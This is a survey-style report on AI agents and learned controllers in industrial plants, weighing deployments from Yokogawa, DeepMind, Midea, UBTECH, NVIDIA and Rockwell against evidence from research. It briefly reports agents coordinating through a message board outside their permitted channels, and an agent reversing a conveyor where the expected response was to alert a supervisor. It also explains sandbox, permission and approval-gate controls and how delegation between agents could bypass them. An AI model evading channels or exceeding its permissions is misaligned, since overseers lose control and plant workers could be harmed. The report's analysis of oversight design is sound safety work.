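In its 2022 account, Yokogawa says that the 35 days required monitoring and "basically, no human intervention". But according to the interviews, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways that hadn't occurred to them. They had an off switch but weren't sure when to use it. In a faster process, a phone call might take too long. The plant staff say the operators are now comfortable with the system.

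Those staff also say they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". But normal operation was manual for these two valves, so the fallback relies on people who can still do a job that the AI has taken over.

After a maintenance shutdown the trial continued for about a year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa reports that keeping the column's liquid level steady took 40% less steam than under manual control, though that isn't a saving for the whole plant. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to get that down to 2%. Yokogawa began selling FKDPP as a service for small controllers in February 2023. In November 2026 it put on sale a version of its DCS with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). A plant with that version may no longer need a special project to use a learned controller.

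### Google's cooling controller

An older precedent comes from data centres, where removing heat cheaply resembles process control. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.

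Software in the cloud checked the AI system's choices against limits that the data centre's operators had set, and the local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. The AI system also discarded actions when its predictions about them were too uncertain. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned the cooling to conventional rules. This fallback is stronger than the one at Yokkaichi because an automatic controller was ready to take over.

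DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% and said it had kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The idea later spread to other buildings, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests at two sites. These figures also come from the developers. An overheated server room is also less dangerous than a hydrogen sulphide release at a gas plant.

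### What limits on setpoints can and can't prevent

Ordinary controls restrict the learned controller at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres, and Yokogawa describes Fadhili in similar terms. Engineers can set a permitted range for each value and limit how much it may change in one step, and they can test both checks completely.

The reward alone is a poor substitute for such checks in the DCS, which reject a forbidden value every time. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. If engineers subtract 100 points whenever the process crosses a limit, an action with a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing it loses 0.1 points on average. If the same action earns 0.2 points by saving steam, training still favours it.

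An inaccurate simulator can cause the controller to make errors that trigger no check. If the simulated heat exchangers are clean and the real ones are dirty, the agents are trained in a simulator that gets more heat from each tonne of steam than the plant does. They may then choose too little steam while staying well inside the permitted range. The plant's measurements will show the shortfall, but the agents have not been trained to correct it because the simulator never included dirty exchangers.

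Even an accurate simulator goes out of date as equipment ages and the feed changes, a problem engineers call drift. The Yokkaichi trial is encouraging because it covered an outdoor temperature range of about 40 °C, but the accounts of what happened after the shutdown are hard to reconcile. In 2023, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant, and presented this as proof of robustness. According to the customer story, though, a new and more stable version started work in April 2022, after the same shutdown. Perhaps the old model still worked and the new one was better, but in that case the year of stable operation is weak evidence of how long a single model lasts. Staff at Yokkaichi can return to the previous model if a new one disappoints, but this doesn't help if a change in the plant makes both models wrong.

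The most troublesome failure is a series of settings that are each allowed but harmful in combination. Suppose an amine unit normally runs with circulation and steam both at 100, and the DCS accepts values between 80 and 120 and changes of up to 5 at a time. In four steps, the agents lower the steam to 80. The solution now returns to the washing column with some acid gas still in it, and the treated gas gets dirtier. The agents respond by raising the circulation to 120, again in four steps. Every step passes the checks, but each unit of solution now gets a third less heat than normal, so it returns with even more acid gas in it.

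Engineers can block this case with a joint limit, such as requiring at least 0.9 units of steam for each unit of circulation. At a circulation of 120, the DCS would then require at least 108 units of steam. But someone has to think of each combination first, and ten adjustable values form 45 pairs, even without counting groups of three. The solution also takes time to travel between the columns, so the gas may still look clean when the harmful steps begin. A program that forecasts the next hour before accepting a change could catch the slow build-up, provided its forecasts don't come from the simulator that misled the agents.

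## Central AI dispatchers at Midea and Zeekr factories in China

A central dispatcher is a program that keeps a factory's list of jobs, tracks which machines are free and decides which machine does which job next. Two Chinese companies have described AI versions. The appliance maker Midea runs one at its washing machine plant in Jingzhou, Hubei province. The robot maker UBTECH has tried another with humanoid robots at a car plant in Ningbo that belongs to Zeekr, an electric-car brand of the Geely group.

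The design is closer to the command tree at Gaithersburg than to the auctions in Stuttgart. A central dispatcher can hold back one robot when two need the same narrow aisle, but it is a single point of failure, like the ordering system whose failure halted fourteen Toyota plants in 2023.

### Midea's factory brain

Midea's Jingzhou plant began operating in 2022 and can make up to 15 million washing machines and dryers a year, as Dou reports in *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification* (2025). Its dispatcher, which Midea calls a "factory brain", assigns work to 14 AI agents in 38 "scenarios", from energy use to quality control and maintenance.

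The agents also exchange messages directly, according to KrASIA's *Midea’s “AI agent factory” signals a new model for global manufacturing*, so some coordination may bypass the factory brain. The published accounts don't explain which instruction an agent follows when the factory brain's order conflicts with another agent's request. They mention large AI models but don't identify which agents use a language model, so it's unclear whether the factory brain is an orchestrator in the strict sense.

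Some of the equipment the agents direct is conventional. In the injection moulding workshop, the factory brain controls 81 mobile robots that carry materials, according to Metrology News' *World's First Intelligent Agent Factory Defines Self-Optimizing Smart Manufacturing*. At a station that fastens rear covers to dryers, a planning agent recognises the dryer model from camera images, and a robot arm switches to the matching screw-tightening program.

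### One drum, from robot to verdict

KrASIA describes the first inspection of a plastic washing machine drum. The inspection involves Miro, a wheeled humanoid robot that Midea developed and the factory brain directs.

1. Miro carries the newly moulded drum to an inspection station.
2. A 3D camera measures the drum and checks its appearance.
3. The quality-control agent receives the results as they come in, and the system opens a work order.
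4. If the drum passes, Miro returns to collect it. If it has defects, the system works with the agents for process settings and maintenance to adjust the moulding machine.

In the last step, the agents go from judging a part to adjusting the machine that makes it. KrASIA doesn't mention a person who approves the change or a limit on its size. Suppose the camera overstates every drum's width by half a millimetre. The agents would adjust the machine until the drums were half a millimetre too narrow, and the camera would then measure them as perfect. The factory brain's records would improve, and people would discover the error only when someone used a different gauge or a drum didn't fit at assembly.

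Other inspections involve a worker wearing AI glasses. The system highlights places where faults have been common, based on market data and earlier inspections. The glasses photograph the material, and the research and quality-control agents fetch the drawing, compare it with the image and return a result. A worker holding the part can notice something the comparison missed, but may be less likely to look for new kinds of fault in places the glasses haven't highlighted.

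### The 80% and 90% claims

The best-known figures for Jingzhou are an average efficiency gain of over 80% and a 90% faster scheduling response. According to Dou, Lv Hongzhi, the plant's general manager, gave the first figure at a press conference in August 2025. The second has no named speaker, though Newsgd's *Midea's AI agent factory sets new standard in manufacturing* presents it alongside the company's other claims. No one outside Midea appears to have published a measurement of either.

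It isn't clear what the figures mean. An 80% gain could mean that a task takes 80% less time, making it five times as fast, or that output per hour rises by 80%, which cuts the time per task by about 44%. If a scheduler used to take ten minutes, "90% faster" could mean that it now takes one minute or a little over five. The accounts also differ on how long tasks that used to take hours now take, with KrASIA reporting seconds and Lv a few minutes.

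Lv said the glasses cut an inspection from 15 minutes to 30 seconds. Metrology News adds that this is the first-article inspection, a check of the first part before the rest of the batch is made. A plant that did 20 of these in a shift would save nearly five hours of inspectors' time. Midea hasn't said how many faults the faster check misses compared with the slower one, and a fault missed at this stage can spoil the whole batch.

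### What the world record verifies

The World Record Certification Agency (WRCA) certified Midea's Jingzhou factory as the first AI agent factory to cover multiple scenarios. At the press conference, a WRCA officer said the factory had 14 agents covering 38 scenarios. Metrology News reports that WRCA inspected the site, audited the technology and validated data, but the accounts of the award don't describe the tests or the pass mark.

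WRCA also gave a Chinese city known for Buddhist scroll painting the title "World's Largest Thangka Art Capital", according to Get News' *World Record Certification Released* (2025). Get News' *GoFans BlackGold Down Jacket has earned seven World Records certifications* (2025) reports that a down jacket brand received seven record titles from WRCA. The British company register lists the firm as a private company with its registered office in Coventry (Companies House, *World Record Certification Limited*).

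The certificate is therefore some evidence that the agents exist and that Midea uses them in the scenarios it lists. Nothing in the accounts suggests that WRCA tested what happens when the factory brain fails or sends a wrong order, and a record title does not certify that a factory meets a machine-safety standard. Whether the factory was the first depends on the definition, since the line in Stuttgart ran on agents about 25 years earlier. In its half-year results, Midea (2025) gives the title as the first "Intelligent Factory" of its kind, without mentioning agents.

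### Twelve modules for sale

In June 2026, Midea (2026) launched a 12-module package for factories abroad, based on Jingzhou. The company says it proved the package at its refrigeration plant in Thailand, where 13 main agents work in 25 scenarios. It reports that the time from order to delivery fell by 43%, customer complaints by 32% and the share of defective products by half.

The announcement doesn't list the modules or mention a factory brain, so it isn't clear whether buyers get the central dispatcher or only the agents. Several of the gains also have little to do with dispatching. For instance, a multilingual virtual-reality course cut training for new employees in Thailand from eight days to three. If many plants install the same module, a flaw in it could cause failures at all of them.

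### BrainNet's two levels

UBTECH's work at Zeekr began with simpler jobs. In August 2024, Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH's new humanoid robot on duty at Zeekr factory* showed one of its robots lifting a load onto an automated vehicle. By March 2025, UBTECH reported that dozens of its Walker S1 robots were sorting, carrying and assembling parts together. A group photo from the plant shows about 20 robots, according to All About Industries' *Bipedal robots in China trained for teamwork for the first time*.

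Earlier humanoids in car plants had worked alone, as heise online's *UBTech* points out. Once several share a job, something has to decide which robot takes which part of it. UBTECH's software for this, BrainNet, has two levels:

- The "super brain" is a reasoning model that handles images as well as text. UBTECH was developing it with technology from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. It divides a job into tasks, schedules them and assigns them to robots.
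- The "sub-brain", which UBTECH also calls a cerebellum, is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It turns the super brain's instructions into movements.

Suppose an assembly station needs 12 door handles. The super brain might send one robot for the bin, have a second separate left handles from right ones, and tell a third to carry them to the station. The sub-brain works out how to reach into the bin and close the fingers. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025* (2025) reports that the reasoning model on the robot responds in under one second. That is fast enough to choose the next task, but keeping a walking robot upright requires faster software.

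Accounts differ on where the sub-brain is. UBTECH describes both levels as belonging to the group of robots, with computing split between the cloud and hardware on or near the machines. But in Global Times' *In a first, humanoid robots work as team in Chinese auto factory* (2025), UBTECH's vice president Jiao Jichao describes a "mini-brain" in each robot that perceives the robot's surroundings, adjusts its grip and shares updates with the other robots.

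UBTECH's system is a manager-operator design because the super brain assigns work to the robots, though they may share information as equals. The company markets it as swarm intelligence, a term for groups such as ant colonies that organise themselves without a leader. Newsgd's *UBTECH's humanoid robots power swarm intelligence at ZEEKR*, which draws on the company's press release, also describes a centralised control hub.

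### Still in training

The March 2025 reports describe robots in training. UBTECH called the work a "practical training program", in which the robots collected data while carrying out tasks. Early in 2026, the Chinese news site Huanqiu still described the robots' work moving storage boxes in Zeekr's warehouse as practical training.

UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports sales of 921 full-size humanoids and says that work on BrainNet 2.0 continues. Its business review doesn't mention Zeekr. No public source shows that BrainNet has moved into regular production at Zeekr. MERICS's *UBTech*, a comment from a German institute that researches China, says UBTECH's partnerships with big technology firms haven't gone beyond pilots and concept tests.

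The robots' performance helps explain the slow progress. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) quotes UBTECH's chief brand officer as saying that the newer Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes. UBTECH reports a 75% success rate in laboratory tests of loading and unloading. With that success rate, a robot handling 40 parts an hour would fail on ten of them, and each failure would require another attempt or a person's help. A better dispatcher can't prevent these failures, but it does have to track which parts were affected.

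In September 2026 UBTECH opened its own robot factory in Liuzhou. A production-management platform and Siemens software coordinate the humanoids and transport vehicles there, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*. The article doesn't mention BrainNet, so the dispatcher there may be closer to an ordinary manufacturing execution system (MES) than to a reasoning model.

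### If a robot loses contact

Midea's factory brain directs specialised agents, which in turn connect to cameras, robot arms and moulding machines, so a wrong order can alter the product as well as the flow of work. UBTECH describes BrainNet as assigning tasks to robots that handle parts, so its mistakes are more likely to put the wrong part in the wrong place or send two robots to the same place.

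A single 5G network covers the whole Jingzhou factory and supports its robots, line monitoring and AI quality checks, according to *5G Ushers in New Era for Manufacturing*, a case study by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. A network failure could therefore cut off the robots and also blank the screens that would show where they had stopped. The mobile robots can reroute around obstacles, but it is unclear from the accounts whether they can do this without the factory brain.

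In its 2025 filing, UBTECH describes each robot as both an independent execution unit and part of BrainNet, with some of the reasoning done on the robot. This suggests that a robot could finish its current task after losing contact. The filing doesn't show that any robot has done so, or what a robot would do after finishing the task.

Lost contact is also a problem for the dispatcher, because it can't tell a broken robot from one that has only lost its radio link. Suppose a robot goes silent while carrying a bin to station 4. If the dispatcher immediately gives the job to a second robot, both may arrive. A common remedy is to put a time limit on each job. The robot might stop work after 30 seconds without contact, and the dispatcher might wait 45 seconds before reassigning the bin. A two-legged robot has to stop carefully, because it falls over if it just cuts power to its motors.

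Midea's plant still employs people, including inspectors who wear AI glasses, but according to Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025), people are no longer the main operators. The company presents the project as groundwork for "dark factories", which run with almost nobody on the floor, though its chief technology officer acknowledges that large-scale use of humanoids is still exploratory. The reports from Zeekr don't specify who watched the robots or who could stop them. UBTECH has since tested remote control over wireless links between regions, which would let a distant operator take over a robot, but only while the connection works.

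The public record on both systems lacks the evidence that an engineer would need to judge them:

- **Error rates:** how many defective parts the quality-control agent passes, how many good ones it rejects, and how often the dispatcher assigns a job wrongly.
- **Stoppages:** how often the central system goes down, for how long, and how much of the factory stops with it.
- **Interventions:** how many times a shift people overrule an order or rescue a robot. Kiến Thức notes that UBTECH hasn't fully published its robots' uptime or their need for human help.
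- **Fallback tests:** whether anyone has disconnected the dispatcher during production, and what the machines and workers did then.

Midea could produce the last of these fairly cheaply by switching off the factory brain for an hour on a quiet shift, with staff standing by, and counting the washing machines that still came off the line.

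## NVIDIA's factory manager agent and its approval rules

In June 2026 the US chip maker NVIDIA announced the Factory Operations Blueprint (FOX), a design for a factory brain that other companies can build and adapt. NVIDIA published a fuller account in November (NVIDIA, 2026). In FOX, a large language model called the factory manager agent assigns work to specialist agents for visual inspection, robot fleets and root-cause analysis. This makes it an orchestrator in the strict sense, whereas Midea's factory brain may not be one.

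Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes FOX as a single decision layer for machine data, quality systems, work instructions, robot fleets and alerts. An operator can ask FOX about the whole floor, but it could become a single point of failure if the factory stops maintaining the tools people used before.

The manager agent has three main parts. A language model, such as one from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, interprets the task. A program called NemoClaw runs the model's working loop and keeps its memory between tasks. OpenShell, a separate layer of software, enforces rules about what the agent can access. All three parts can run on a computer inside the factory, so production records and images don't have to leave the factory's network.

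Developers who use the blueprint define which decisions an operator must review, so two factories could build the same manager agent but give it very different authority.

### From an inspection alert to a report

NVIDIA's worked example is a line that places components on circuit boards and solders them. An automated optical inspection (AOI) machine photographs the boards and flags anything that looks wrong. The example has four steps, and the agents' roles indicate who decides and who acts at each one.

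| Step | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The AOI machine's image software flags a board | The AOI machine raises the alert |
| Second inspection | The visual inspection agent judges whether the defect is real | The same agent, using NVIDIA's Cosmos vision model |
| Transport to rework | The manager agent arranges the rework | The fleet management agent directs a robot, which carries the board |
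| Final report | The root-cause agent identifies a likely cause; a person decides what to do about it | The agent writes a PDF with evidence and a recommended correction |

NVIDIA demonstrated the fleet management agent with Isaac Sim, its robot simulator. A simulation can show that the agents pass the job along correctly, but it is weak evidence of how the robots would handle a blocked aisle.

Where a factory requires human approval determines which mistakes people can catch. Suppose the AOI machine flags 200 boards a day, of which 20 are faulty, and the visual inspection agent judges 95% of each kind correctly. It clears 171 good boards and one faulty one, and it confirms 28 as defective, nine of them wrongly. An operator who must approve every trip to rework sees those 28 and can keep the nine good boards from being sent, but never sees the faulty board that the agent cleared. If someone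 also checked 20 of the 172 cleared boards each day, they would find a missed fault about once every nine days.

The manager agent can also retrain the inspection models. According to NVIDIA's June announcement, it can find gaps in their accuracy, collect or generate training images, and deploy the new version. An approval step is more valuable here than for a decision about a single board, because a worse model would misjudge boards until somebody noticed.

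People also need to read the final report critically. The root-cause agent uses software that looks for unusual patterns in measurements over time. It might find that the soldering oven ran cool just before the faults appeared, when the real cause could be a bad batch of solder paste that arrived the same morning. A person who sees only the evidence the agent selected may approve the wrong repair.

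In a related NVIDIA design, an agent takes one alarm, looks up its history and the relevant procedure, and within seconds returns a suspected cause and a recommended action. Machines often raise hundreds of alarms an hour, so recommendations could arrive faster than anyone can judge them. The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery illustrates this human limit.

### Rules the model can't change

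A factory can instruct the manager agent never to change an oven temperature without approval. The model processes that instruction together with alarms, shift notes and messages from other agents, and is not guaranteed to follow it every time. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントの暴走をミリ秒で阻止、NVIDIAが企業向け安全基盤「OpenShell」を提供* (2026) lists ambiguous instructions, faulty tools and unexpected results among the things that can make an agent stray from its original limits.

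"An agent cannot govern itself," as NVIDIA (2026) put it in October, in an account of how OpenShell works. The software treats every agent as untrusted and has four components:

- **The sandbox** isolates the agent and restricts the files and processes it can use.
- **The supervisor** runs outside the sandbox. It checks each outgoing request against a policy and controls access to passwords and keys.
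- **The gateway** manages the sandboxes and their policies.
- **The policy prover** checks by formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, that a policy permits nothing above a ceiling the organisation has set.

On the circuit-board line, a policy might let the manager agent read inspection results and create rework orders, and nothing else. If the agent tries to raise the oven temperature, the supervisor finds no matching permission and blocks the request. The oven stays at its old setpoint whether the model misread a maintenance note or had a good reason for the change.

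An approval gate is less absolute, since the action can go ahead once a person consents. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design that denies network connections by default and requires a person to approve any action that changes a system. "AI factories" here means data centres, and the examples are office tasks such as merging code or updating tickets. On a shop floor, the equivalent actions would be sending a robot or writing a setpoint.

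The gate has to control the command sent to the oven as well as the conversation with the operator. If the operator approves a five-degree change and the agent then writes its own command, the agent could still send a 50-degree change. It is safer for the gate's software to send the exact command that the operator saw.

In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents under test had coordinated in July through a message board outside their permitted channels. An instruction or intended boundary offers little protection if agents can still get around it.

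In a hierarchy of agents, the manager agent may have no permission to write to the oven but still be able to do so by giving orders to a process agent that has permission. To prevent this, engineers have to deny the permission to both agents or make the process agent's access depend on where the request came from.

Access rules also don't prevent permitted actions that make no sense. An agent with permission to create rework orders can send every board on the line to rework. A limit of, say, 20 orders an hour would contain the damage, much as a joint limit on steam and circulation would at a gas plant.

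People still have to write the policies. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce and audit AI agent permissions* (2026) recommends keeping them as text files under version control, so colleagues review each change as they would a change to a program. The prover adds a check that doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. If P is the set of actions a policy permits and C is the ceiling, the policy passes only if P ⊆ C, meaning every permitted action is also within the ceiling. A new policy that added oven setpoints would fail unless C already included them, but the proof can't show that C itself is sensible.

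In October 2026 NVIDIA combined OpenShell with its own hardware. Security software called Sentry monitors the agents from a separate processor, so it can keep enforcing the rules even if an attacker gets past the software layer. Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds, and linked ServiceNow software can revoke an agent's access within seconds, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). Both response times come from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.

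They also apply only to the agent, so the factory still needs a fallback for machines that are already carrying out its orders.

*Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has handed OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit body, and that more than 100 organisations use it. Outsiders can inspect the code, which is an advantage over a closed product. The number of users doesn't show how well OpenShell would contain an agent on a factory floor.

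### Siemens in Erlangen and the first users in Taiwan

The Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, makes more than a thousand products a year, so it often has to reconfigure its lines. When a rush order arrives, agents built with FOX run simulations that account for costs, existing orders, supplies and line setups. A planner would otherwise have to query each system by hand. Running a simulation changes nothing on the line, so this use needs much less authority than dispatching robots.

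NVIDIA says the system can cut costs by "up to 20%", but a saving of 3% would also fit that claim. NVIDIA doesn't specify which costs it means or what it compares them with.

A second Siemens project prepares the AOI machines before the first board is built. Siemens software assembles a virtual model of the board, and NVIDIA's Cosmos generates realistic images of good and defective examples, which engineers use to set up the inspection. NVIDIA says this can shorten time to market by "up to 40%". *Siemens и Nvidia научат ИИ искать дефекты на платах* (2026) gives three more figures: 85% less manual engineering on inspection programs, 40% fewer false alarms, and over 5% more products that pass the first time. It describes them as project targets, not results of an independent industrial trial.

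Fewer false alarms would help a manager agent, because each one can trigger a second inspection and a robot trip. However, a factory that combined this project with the FOX example would use Cosmos both to create the training images and to check the boards that AOI flags, so the two inspections could share a common-cause failure. If Cosmos represents some kind of solder defect badly, the AOI machine may miss it, and the second inspection may dismiss the cases that AOI does catch.

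NVIDIA names four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first to deploy FOX manager agents, and most of their figures are projections:

- **Foxconn** is building a system that connects hundreds of specialised agents and runs alongside live production. It projects an 80% improvement in the time needed to find root causes and a 10% decrease in machine failures.
- **Pegatron** expects to cut the cost of redundant equipment by 15%, because better use of its robots would let it do without expensive standby machines.
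- **Advantech** has a manager agent running heating, ventilation, air conditioning and lighting in its own factories, and projects a 10% cut in energy use.
- **Wistron** is building agents that analyse and coordinate circuit-board lines.

Pegatron's estimated saving may not account for the loss of backup capacity. Standby machines also keep a line going when something breaks, so a factory that sells them depends more heavily on the agent that made them seem unnecessary.

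### Rockwell's agents work mainly for engineers

Rockwell Automation, a US maker of industrial controllers, launched a different kind of orchestration platform, FactoryTalk Conductor, in October 2026. It links AI agents and engineering tools. An engineer types a request in plain language, and the platform connects the programs and agents needed to carry it out (Lagonsin, 2026, *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories*).

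At launch, the platform is due to work with Rockwell's tools for programming PLCs, emulating controllers, simulating production lines and designing operator screens. For example, an engineer could have an agent draft the PLC program for a new conveyor sequence, then test it on a simulated line before using it on a real one. This resembles the design-stage use of language models for which Du and Chan found the strongest guarantees.

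The conveyor then runs without the model, so a slow or missing answer can't stop it. But if testing misses a mistake in the code, the PLC will repeat it in every cycle, and switching off the AI won't undo it. Factories that use the platform need a record of which code an agent wrote and who approved it.

Rockwell also plans links to Plex, its production-management software, and Fiix, its maintenance software. These links could involve the agents more closely in daily operations. Customers can add their own agents alongside the ones Rockwell has verified, and each added agent needs its own permissions.

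### Twenty-four cleaning runs at a beverage plant

The best documented deployment in this group gives its language model almost no authority. *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro et al., 2026) describes a system installed for six months at a VivaWild Beverages plant. The system monitored the plant's clean-in-place process, which washes equipment without dismantling it. A typical cycle pumps rinse water, alkali, acid and a sanitiser through the equipment in turn, and each stage has its own limits on temperature, flow and contact time.

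The system has three layers. PLCs run the cleaning with the same logic as before. Rule-based agents read the sensors, label the state of each stage and raise alarms. A language model answers operators' questions about the same data, such as why a stage triggered a warning. If the model fails or gives a fabricated answer, the alarms still work and the cleaning continues.

The rules check for problems that ordinary alarms miss. A flow 10% below its best value can still meet the cleaning specification, so it doesn't trigger a simple threshold alarm. If the same shortfall recurs run after run, the pump may be wearing out, and the plant can repair it before it fails.

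González-Potes and colleagues monitored 24 complete runs and analysed three in detail: a normal one, one with early warnings, and one with several faults developing at once. The sanitising stages stayed within specification in all three, but the AI didn't control the cleaning, so that result reflects the plant's existing controls more than the new system. Spot checks of the model's answers are more informative, and found a median numerical error below 3%. The median doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and those are the most likely to send a technician to the wrong pump.

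The sample of 24 monitored runs is small, perhaps 4 to 13% of the total, since a plant that cleans one to three times a day would do roughly 180 to 540 runs in six months. The researchers also picked the three cases deliberately, and they present the study as a demonstration that the design works in a real plant, not as an estimate of how often it is right. The study is still more informative for an engineer than the figures from Erlangen or Taiwan, because the researchers explain what they measured and how they chose the cases.

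### How much authority agents have in practice

Most industrial companies have not yet given agents much authority over production, according to TechTarget. A 2026 qualitative study it cites found that many organisations still struggle to verify agents' output. The same input can yield different results, the agents lack knowledge specific to the plant, and companies have no settled standards for qualifying them, so people still check the agents' work before anyone relies on it.

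According to Lagonsin, Rockwell's own survey report found that a third of manufacturing operations are already "AI-augmented", but that label could cover both a chatbot that searches manuals and an agent that dispatches robots.

Some suppliers are moving towards giving agents more authority. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have announced agents for process plants and heavy industry that can propose a remedy or start one themselves, then check whether it worked. According to Kiến Thức's *Schneider Electric bắt tay NVIDIA phát triển AI*, the companies haven't published any figures for savings, and important decisions remain with people. The risk depends largely on which decisions the companies count as important. Restarting a pump, unlike restarting a monitoring server, could send liquid through a pipe that someone may have opened for repair.

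Among the FOX users, Advantech describes the most independent agent, which controls air conditioning and lighting. Mistakes there mostly waste electricity or leave people uncomfortable, so it is reasonable to let an agent act without prior approval.

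## One simulated factory run under three agent architectures

Midea, UBTECH and the first FOX users have published very little about what their agents do when equipment fails. Two research groups in Germany have tested this on small laboratory factories. Yuchen Xia and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart built a manager agent that directs operator agents, and scored its decisions. Researchers from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich later simulated one factory under three arrangements of agents and deliberately broke parts of it.

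### A manager and its operators in Stuttgart

The Stuttgart laboratory has separate modules for jobs such as storage, painting and inspection, and a robot carries parts between them. In *Towards autonomous system* (Xia, Shenoy and colleagues, 2023), a manager agent has information about what each module can do and plans the work. An operator agent in each module turns a step of the plan into calls to the machine.

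In the example, a customer returns a wooden nameplate because the logo on the back is missing. Nobody has written a program for returned nameplates. The manager plans to fetch the nameplate from storage, take it to the painting module, print the logo, have it inspected and put it back. For the first trip, the transport robot's operator agent makes five calls: dock at the storage module, load, undock, dock at the painting module and unload.

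The researchers checked 50 plans from text-davinci-003, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They found that 96% would run without an error and 88% would make the right product, but only 6% used the fewest possible steps. About four of the 50 plans would have run smoothly but made the wrong thing, which is worse than stopping with an error because no alarm goes off. It is unclear how varied the test was, because the original paper describes 50 samples for the manager example, while Xia's thesis describes 50 different tasks.

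These first agents had no memory. The manager wrote a plan and never learned what came of it.

### Turning machine signals into a log

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed this with an event log in *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation*. The log relies on a digital twin, software that keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the equipment and lets other programs read its state and call its functions. A program called the data observer watches the PLC readings and writes a timestamped sentence when something relevant changes, such as "Sensor BG56 detects an object at the entrance".

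Each agent subscribes only to the log entries it needs. It responds with a short reason and a command, such as to run the conveyor forward for ten seconds. The command and its effects become new log entries, which the agent reads before it acts again.

Engineers decide in advance which changes produce an entry. If they wrote no rule for a rise in motor current, the agents can't learn that a motor is straining. The model takes 0.1 to 1 second to answer on a local server and 1 to 10 seconds in the cloud, so the researchers consult it only when the operation can pause or when nothing that happens during the wait would change the decision.

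In one test, a workpiece failed to arrive after the conveyor had run for ten seconds. "Wait five seconds" would be a valid command, but the part would still be stuck. The researchers preferred that the agent alert the human supervisor. Over 100 test situations, human judges found 88% of the commands from OpenAI's GPT-4o effective.

In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) gave a later version a stricter test, in which the command had to match a reference answer. The test had 68 routine cases covered by the agent's written instructions and 32 unexpected cases that were not. GPT-4o got all the routine cases right but only 41% of the unexpected ones, for an overall score of 81%.

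In Xia's example of a wrong answer, a conveyor failed to move forward, and the model ran it in reverse for two seconds to clear a possible jam. The reference answer was to alert the supervisor. A technician might also try reversing the conveyor, but would first check that nobody had a hand in the machine.

After further training on examples from the system, GPT-4o scored 100%. However, the researchers trained and tested it on the same fixed set of cases, so the score shows that the model can learn those cases but is little evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

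Each case also asked for just one command, but a job needs many. If an agent gets each command right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-command job without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Xia and colleagues concluded that an agent with less than 100% accuracy should propose actions for a person to approve.

### Six modules around a conveyor

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) tested complete jobs in a simulation of a small demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. Six modules stand around a hexagonal conveyor, one at each edge. One dispenses plates, two insert blocks, one inspects the result, one removes blocks from rejected plates, and one hands finished plates to a delivery vehicle. The simplest order takes 18 calls to the machines.

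Three existing standards connect the agents to this equipment:

- **OPC UA** lets a machine offer its data and functions to other software in a common format. Each module's actions, such as inserting a block, are OPC UA functions.
- **Model Context Protocol (MCP)** presents such functions to a language model as tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs.
- **MQTT** carries messages. A program publishes a message under a named topic, and a central program called the broker passes it to every subscriber.

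The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work, and each one puts the conveyor under different control:

- **Orchestrator:** A central agent assigns work to six module agents and waits for their replies. It also runs the conveyor itself.
- **Peer-to-peer:** Six module agents pass the job along by sending one another messages. Each agent controls the conveyor at its own edge and can address only certain other agents.
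- **Single agent:** One agent, which the researchers call monolithic, has the tools for every module and for the conveyor.

The researchers used one language model for every role: Gemma4:31B, an open model with about 31 billion parameters. They ran it on their own graphics card so that delays at a cloud provider wouldn't distort the timings. They also set the model to vary its answers, so agents could try different remedies when a run was repeated.

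### Telling the agents where everything is

In Stuttgart, an agent had to work out the state of the equipment from a list of events. Köhle and colleagues instead give the model this state directly. A program called the state tracker records where each plate is, which parts of the conveyor are occupied, which blocks are in stock and what the inspections found. Before every decision, software inserts this summary at the top of the text the model reads, a method called state injection.

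The researchers tested the value of state injection by removing it from the single-agent design, the only one in which an agent could reconstruct the whole state from its own past actions. The share of solved runs fell from 93% to 88%, a difference of only about four runs in 90, though the researchers call state injection critical for diagnosing faults. On the conveyor fault, where injection should matter most, the agent solved four of ten runs with it and two without, a difference that could easily be chance.

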